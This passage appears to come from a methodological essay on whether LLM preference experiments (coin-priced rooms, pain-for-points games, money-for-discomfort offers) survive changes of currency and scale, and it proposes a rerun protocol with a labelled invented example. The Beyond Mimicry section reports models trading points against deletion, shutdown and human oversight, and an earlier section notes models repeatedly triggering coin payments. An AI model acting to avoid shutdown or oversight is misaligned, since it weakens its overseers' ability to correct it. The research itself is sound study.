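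Ten sessions per condition are too few to establish the smaller differences. Opus 4's share fell by 5.6 percentage points when entry cost coins (standard error about 4.3) and by 9.3 points when entry paid (standard error about 6.6), though Tagliabue and Dung call the decline significant. Sonnet 4's decline is much more convincing, at 27 points when entry cost coins, with a standard error of 5.7.

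Tagliabue and Dung argue that a tenfold difference in price should have pushed visits to the favourite room towards zero, so a share of about 25% still suggests a strong preference. This argument is weak because the fee bought entry to a whole room rather than a single letter. A model could enter all four rooms once and read everything in them for 42 coins. In 26 of the 28 sessions with a recorded final balance, the model finished with at least 128 of its 200 coins. A model with no other use for coins had little reason to respond to the prices.

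Sonnet 4's response therefore needs another explanation. The model may have treated coins as worth keeping, or it may have misunderstood the rules, since it often did not recognise that it could stay in a room after paying once. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they never told the models what the coins were for or how many counted as a lot.

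A more serious problem with the paying condition is that the coins resemble a score, because the model starts from zero, sees its balance at every step and has nothing to buy. The model is also paid for entering a room, not for reading. Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes, which takes at least 57 paid entries, but opened only about 12 letters. Sonnet 4 finished two sessions with 984 and 1,162 coins by repeatedly triggering the payment. These sessions show that the models would collect coins, but give little evidence of how much criticism they would put up with to earn them.

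Every session used the word "coins" and the same amounts, so the experiment can't show whether either affected the results. A separate experiment gives some reason to suspect that they could. Tagliabue and Dung gave the same models a wellbeing questionnaire scored from 42 to 294, and asking for each answer inside a code block raised Opus 4's average score from 178 to 204. The questionnaire measured what the model said about itself rather than what it chose, but the formatting request was as irrelevant as a currency label.

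### The same rooms in other units

The next table rescales both conditions.

| Amount | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs: endowment | 20 | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Costs: favourite room | 2 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Costs: coding, repetitive | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Costs: criticism | 0.2 | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| Payments: endowment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Payments: favourite room | 0.2 | 2 | 20 | 200 |
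| Payments: coding, repetitive | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Payments: criticism | 2 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |

Any label can go with any column. These are three of the possible announcements for the cost condition, without commas in the numbers so that the format stays the same:

- "You have 20 points. The rooms cost 2, 1, 1 and 0.2 points to enter."
- "You have 2000 credits. The rooms cost 200, 100, 100 and 20 credits to enter."
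- "You have 20000 dollars. The rooms cost 2000, 1000, 1000 and 200 dollars to enter."

The price of 0.2 is the only fraction, so a change in behaviour at λ = 0.1 could come from the fraction or from the small amounts in general. Adding λ = 0.5 separates the two explanations, because its endowment of 100 and prices of 10, 5, 5 and 1 are smaller but all whole numbers. Experimenters who work with people often avoid fractions. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) multiplied the payoffs in one set of games by 250 so that every payoff was at least one point. In another set, it multiplied them by 100 and then added 50. Adding a constant is harmless in a game, but it would change the ratios between the room prices. With 50 added, the favourite room would cost 70 and the criticism room 52, so the favourite would no longer be ten times as expensive.

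Fractions can also cause software errors. Standard Python arithmetic adds three payments of 0.2 to get 0.6000000000000001, and showing the model this balance changes the experiment. Storing amounts as whole numbers of tenths and converting them only for display avoids the error.

Numbers that aren't amounts of the unit have to stay fixed, including the 20 letters per room and the four letters before the announcement. Some of them match prices, such as at λ = 1, where the favourite room costs 20 coins and holds 20 letters. At λ = 0.1, the whole-number prices could be confused with the room numbers. Naming the rooms after colours prevents this confusion.

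The most important addition is a sentence such as "Coins can only be used to enter rooms, and any left at the end are worth nothing." This makes the rescaled cost condition the same decision problem as the original.

In the paying condition, the model needs something to buy. For example, the experimenter could add a fifth room with new letters on the favourite subjects, at 100 coins per visit, and multiply that price by λ too. Paying the model only when it answers a new letter would stop it from earning coins by walking in and out. A version that starts with 100 coins would show whether the empty balance encourages collecting. Rescaling can't test this, because zero multiplied by λ is still zero.

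### One point against a stated pain

The second design, which is older and simpler, comes from *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024). The researchers told nine models to choose 1, 2 or 3, that they would get that many points, and that their goal was to maximise points. In the pain version, choosing 3 would also bring "a momentary feeling of pain" of a stated intensity. In the pleasure version, choosing 2 would bring pleasure. The intensity was either a number from 1 to 10 or one of eight descriptions, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" (or "exhilarating", for pleasure). The researchers ran each prompt 50 times. Without pain or pleasure, every model chose 3 in all 50 runs.

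On the numerical pain scale, three models took the most points at low intensities and then switched. This table gives the percentage of runs in which they chose 3.

| Pain level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 100 | 30 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 96 | 100 | 40 | 22 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Command R+ | 98 | 98 | 98 | 100 | 86 | 24 | 34 | 10 |

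GPT-4o and Command R+ also switched to the pleasurable option on both scales, and GPT-4o mini did so on the verbal one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Command R+ showed thresholds on the verbal pain scale, although Command R+ went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating". Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided pain and ignored pleasure at every level. Keeling and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness may explain this absolute avoidance. These models are now old, so the results matter mainly because they began a line of experiments.

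The threshold measures how much pain outweighs a single point, the difference between choosing 3 and choosing 2. If one point is worth a to the model, it should switch when the pain is worse than a. Multiplying all payoffs by λ makes the difference λ points, so the model should then switch when the pain is worse than λa. Suppose each step up the pain scale adds the same amount of badness and the original threshold is 3. Doubling the points should move the threshold to 6. Multiplying them by 10 should move it to 30, which is off the scale, so the model would accept even the worst pain listed. A threshold that moves when the points are rescaled therefore doesn't show that the model is inconsistent.

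It would be more surprising if the threshold stayed the same. The model's choices might depend on the size of the extra points relative to the largest prize, or the model might have a fixed limit on acceptable pain regardless of the reward. Testing three sets of payoffs can distinguish these explanations, and the next table shows the thresholds each explanation predicts.

| Points for the three options | Counts the extra points | Compares them with the top prize | Has a fixed limit on pain |
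|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |

In the last row, the best option still earns one point more than the next, but that point is a sixth of the top prize instead of a third. Small scale factors suit models with thresholds in the middle of the scale. For a model like Gemini 1.5 Pro, which avoided even the mildest pain, a factor of 100 would be more informative, because a large enough reward might reveal a threshold.

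The digit the model writes in this game is both the name of the option and the number of points it earns, which complicates rescaling. If "3" is now worth 30 points, the number chosen no longer equals the points received. The experimenter should instead call the options A, B and C, state their points separately, and check that this change alone doesn't shift the original thresholds before rescaling the points.

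As with conversation topics, a stated exchange rate makes rescaling neutral. For example, each point could be worth a one-cent donation to a charity at the original scale and a tenth of a cent at λ = 10. The threshold should then stay the same.

### Later versions of the game

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) replaced pain with five consequences for the model: deletion, shutdown, human oversight, reduced computing power or lost capabilities. A sixth version offered free time for choosing 2. They tested eight models on each version at eleven intensities, from 0 to 10, with 50 runs per intensity. Intensity had a statistically significant effect on choices in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, and 15 of these had a threshold within the scale. Only five met the researchers' stricter standard, which also required a large enough change and a gradual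 or clean switch.

The thresholds differed greatly between consequences. GPT-4o gave up the extra point at a level of about 2.3 for reduced computing power but not until 7.3 for oversight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched at 4.5 for deletion, where each level stood for a 10% chance, so it accepted a 40% risk and refused a 50% one. That might reflect a considered trade-off or a tendency to switch at the round figure of 50%.

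The researchers also reran every prompt with an added statement that this was the final round, to test whether models were protecting their ability to earn points later. Gemini 2.5 Pro's thresholds barely changed, but GPT-4o's threshold for oversight fell from 7.3 to 3.8, which shows that one extra sentence can move a threshold a long way. Small shifts are uncertain because the rerun used only ten runs per intensity. Mikaelson and colleagues kept the payoffs at 1, 2 and 3 points throughout, so nobody knows whether their thresholds would hold with other amounts.

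In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) ran the original prompts on Gemma-2-9B-it, a small open model. The model avoided the painful option almost completely at every intensity. Pushing its internal activity from "pain" towards "pleasure" changed the balance between answering 2 and answering 3. Because those digits are also the payoffs, repeating the experiment with lettered options would make it clearer what the intervention changed.

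*Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) varied the amount of money offered. Six models decided on a user's behalf whether to accept payments between €0.10 and €1,000 in return for the user waiting, walking, going hungry or receiving an electric shock. The researchers estimated the payment that each model accepted half the time. For a 60-minute wait, it ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

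Acceptance mostly rose with the payment, as it should, but some models suddenly rejected offers of €10, €100 or €1,000. This was clearest in DeepSeek-V3 for waiting and Llama 3.3 70B for hunger. It could be a round-number effect, or the models may have reacted to the phrase "0 cents", which presumably appeared in these offers because the prompt stated every amount in euros and cents. Offers of €20 and €200 would help separate these explanations. In the four-room experiment, the middle prices are 10, 100 and 1,000 at the three largest scales, so a rerun should include a factor such as 3, which makes the middle prices 30.

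The prices also depended on wording. Writing the request in the first person lowered GPT-4o's price for the wait from €5.32 to €2.49 and raised Gemini's from €0.20 to €1.19. Having Mixtral 8x22B reason before answering cut its price from €7.95 to €0.55. Cedro and colleagues did not restate the same offers in cents or another currency, so their results don't show how much the currency label contributed.

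Some experiments avoid the problem by using no currency. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) required twenty models to carry out the tasks they chose, and found that the models picked the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. The longer version requires more work from the model, so the choice has a real consequence and researchers don't need to set an exchange rate.

### A protocol for the rerun

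The following steps use the cost condition of the four-room experiment.

1. Repeat the original. The three Claude models are several generations old, so the experimenter first has to check that the finding appears in the model under test, with coins and the published amounts. If it doesn't, there is nothing to test for robustness yet.

2. State what the unit is for. The prompt should say that coins only buy entry, that one payment covers a whole visit and that leftover coins are worth nothing. These sentences are themselves a change, so they need a comparison with the original wording.

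3. Fix the outcome. A suitable one is the share of letters from the favourite room minus the share from the criticism room, counting only letters opened after the announcement. The experimenter also sets the tolerance before running any new labels or scales.

4. Build the grid. Four labels (coins, points, credits and dollars), four scales (λ = 0.1, 1, 10 and 100) and two endowments make 32 versions. An invented word can replace one of the labels. At λ = 1, the endowments could be 200 coins and 60 coins. With 60, the model can enter every room once but can't then afford the favourite room again.

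5. Run matched sets. Each set uses one arrangement of rooms and letters in all 32 versions, each in a new conversation. With 25 sets there are 800 sessions, or 200 for each label and each scale. A limit on the number of actions is better than a time limit, because a slow server would otherwise shorten some sessions.

6. Check comprehension. After the announcement, the software copies the conversation and asks the copy what each room costs, how many visits to the favourite room the model could afford, whether staying longer costs extra and what leftover coins are worth. The original session continues without these questions, so they can't influence its choices.

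7. Check the records. Han and colleagues had their software withhold the results until every combination had the right number of games and the logged payoffs matched the assigned scale. They also required that no more than 2% of decisions in a collection run were defaults recorded after failed replies. Both checks suit this experiment too.

The number of sessions needed depends on how much the outcome varies. In Opus 4's ten published sessions with entry costs, the gap between the two rooms averaged 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 17. With 200 sessions per scale, the difference between two scales would have a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. Matching should reduce the standard error.

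Sessions that fail the comprehension check should stay in the main analysis. If a model misunderstands prices more often at λ = 0.1, discarding those sessions would hide an effect of the numbers. The experimenter can separately report the results without these sessions. Publishing the raw replies, as *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) does for all 11,528 of its responses, lets others try different exclusions.

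The pain game takes much less compute to rerun, because each run is a single short answer. Running each combination of eleven intensities, three sets of payoffs and four labels 50 times produces 6,600 answers. Level 0 checks comprehension, since a model that understands the game should take the most points when there is no pain. Refusals need their own column, because the original analysis counted them together with choices to avoid pain. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in 38 of 50 runs when the pain was "extremely intense".

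### Robust, dependent on units or undecided

The experimenter should judge the rerun by a rule written down alongside the outcome measure. For each new label and scale, the experimenter calculates how far the outcome moved from its value in the original units, with a 90% confidence interval, and compares that interval with the tolerance.

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Robust | For every label and scale, the interval lies entirely within the tolerance |
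| Dependent on units | For at least one label or scale, the interval lies entirely outside the tolerance, and new sessions confirm it |
| Undecided | Anything else |

A verdict of "dependent" needs confirmation because one extreme result is enough to produce it, and testing more versions makes such a result more likely by chance. A verdict of "robust" requires every version to pass, so testing more versions makes it harder to reach.

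The rule applies only to changes that should be neutral. A smaller endowment makes the model poorer, so it may behave differently without being inconsistent. The effect of the endowment should stay the same at each scale. In the pain game, the rule covers rescaling only when the prompt fixes what the points are worth. Changing "points" to "dollars" in that game can also legitimately move a threshold, because a dollar may be worth more to the model than a point.

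A verdict on robustness also applies only to one specific claim. For example, the finding that the model reads more letters in its favourite room than in the criticism room can be robust even if the size of the difference depends on the units.

### An invented example

**The data in this example are invented.** Suppose a pilot of the cost condition finds a gap of about 20 percentage points between the favourite room and the criticism room, and the experimenter sets a tolerance of 8 percentage points in either direction. The full grid then gives these results, with 200 sessions per row and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between sessions. Each scale is compared with λ = 1, and each label with "coins". The intervals do not account for the matching.

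| Version (invented data) | Passed comprehension check | Gap | Change | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 97% | 22 | | |
| λ = 0.1 | 84% | 9 | −13 | −16.3 to −9.7 |
| λ = 10 | 98% | 20 | −2 | −5.3 to 1.3 |
| λ = 100 | 97% | 19 | −3 | −6.3 to 0.3 |
| Coins | 94% | 18 | | |
| Points | 95% | 19 | +1 | −2.3 to 4.3 |
| Credits | 94% | 17 | −1 | −4.3 to 2.3 |
| Dollars | 93% | 16 | −2 | −5.3 to 1.3 |

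All three new labels and the two larger scales pass. At λ = 0.1 the whole interval is below −8, so the experimenter runs 200 new sessions at that scale and 200 at λ = 1. In the new sessions the change is −12, with an interval from −15.3 to −8.7, so the size of the gap depends on the units.

The weaker claim, that the model reads more in its favourite room, holds in every row. Even at λ = 0.1, the gap is 9 points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 12.

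In the comprehension check, the model misunderstood the rules more often when one of the prices was 0.2, which may explain the smaller gap. To test this, the experimenter runs 200 sessions at λ = 0.5, where every price is a whole number, and finds a gap of 21. Small amounts alone therefore don't seem to be the problem. The experimenter can then report the size of the gap for whole-number prices and warn that it shrank when one price was a fraction.

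The averages could still hide an effect that occurs only in one combination, such as dollars at λ = 100. Each combination of label and scale has 50 sessions, which is enough to detect a shift of 15 points but not to rule out a shift of 8. With ten sessions per row, as in each condition of the original experiment, the intervals would extend almost 15 points in each direction, so the same changes would be inconclusive in every comparison.
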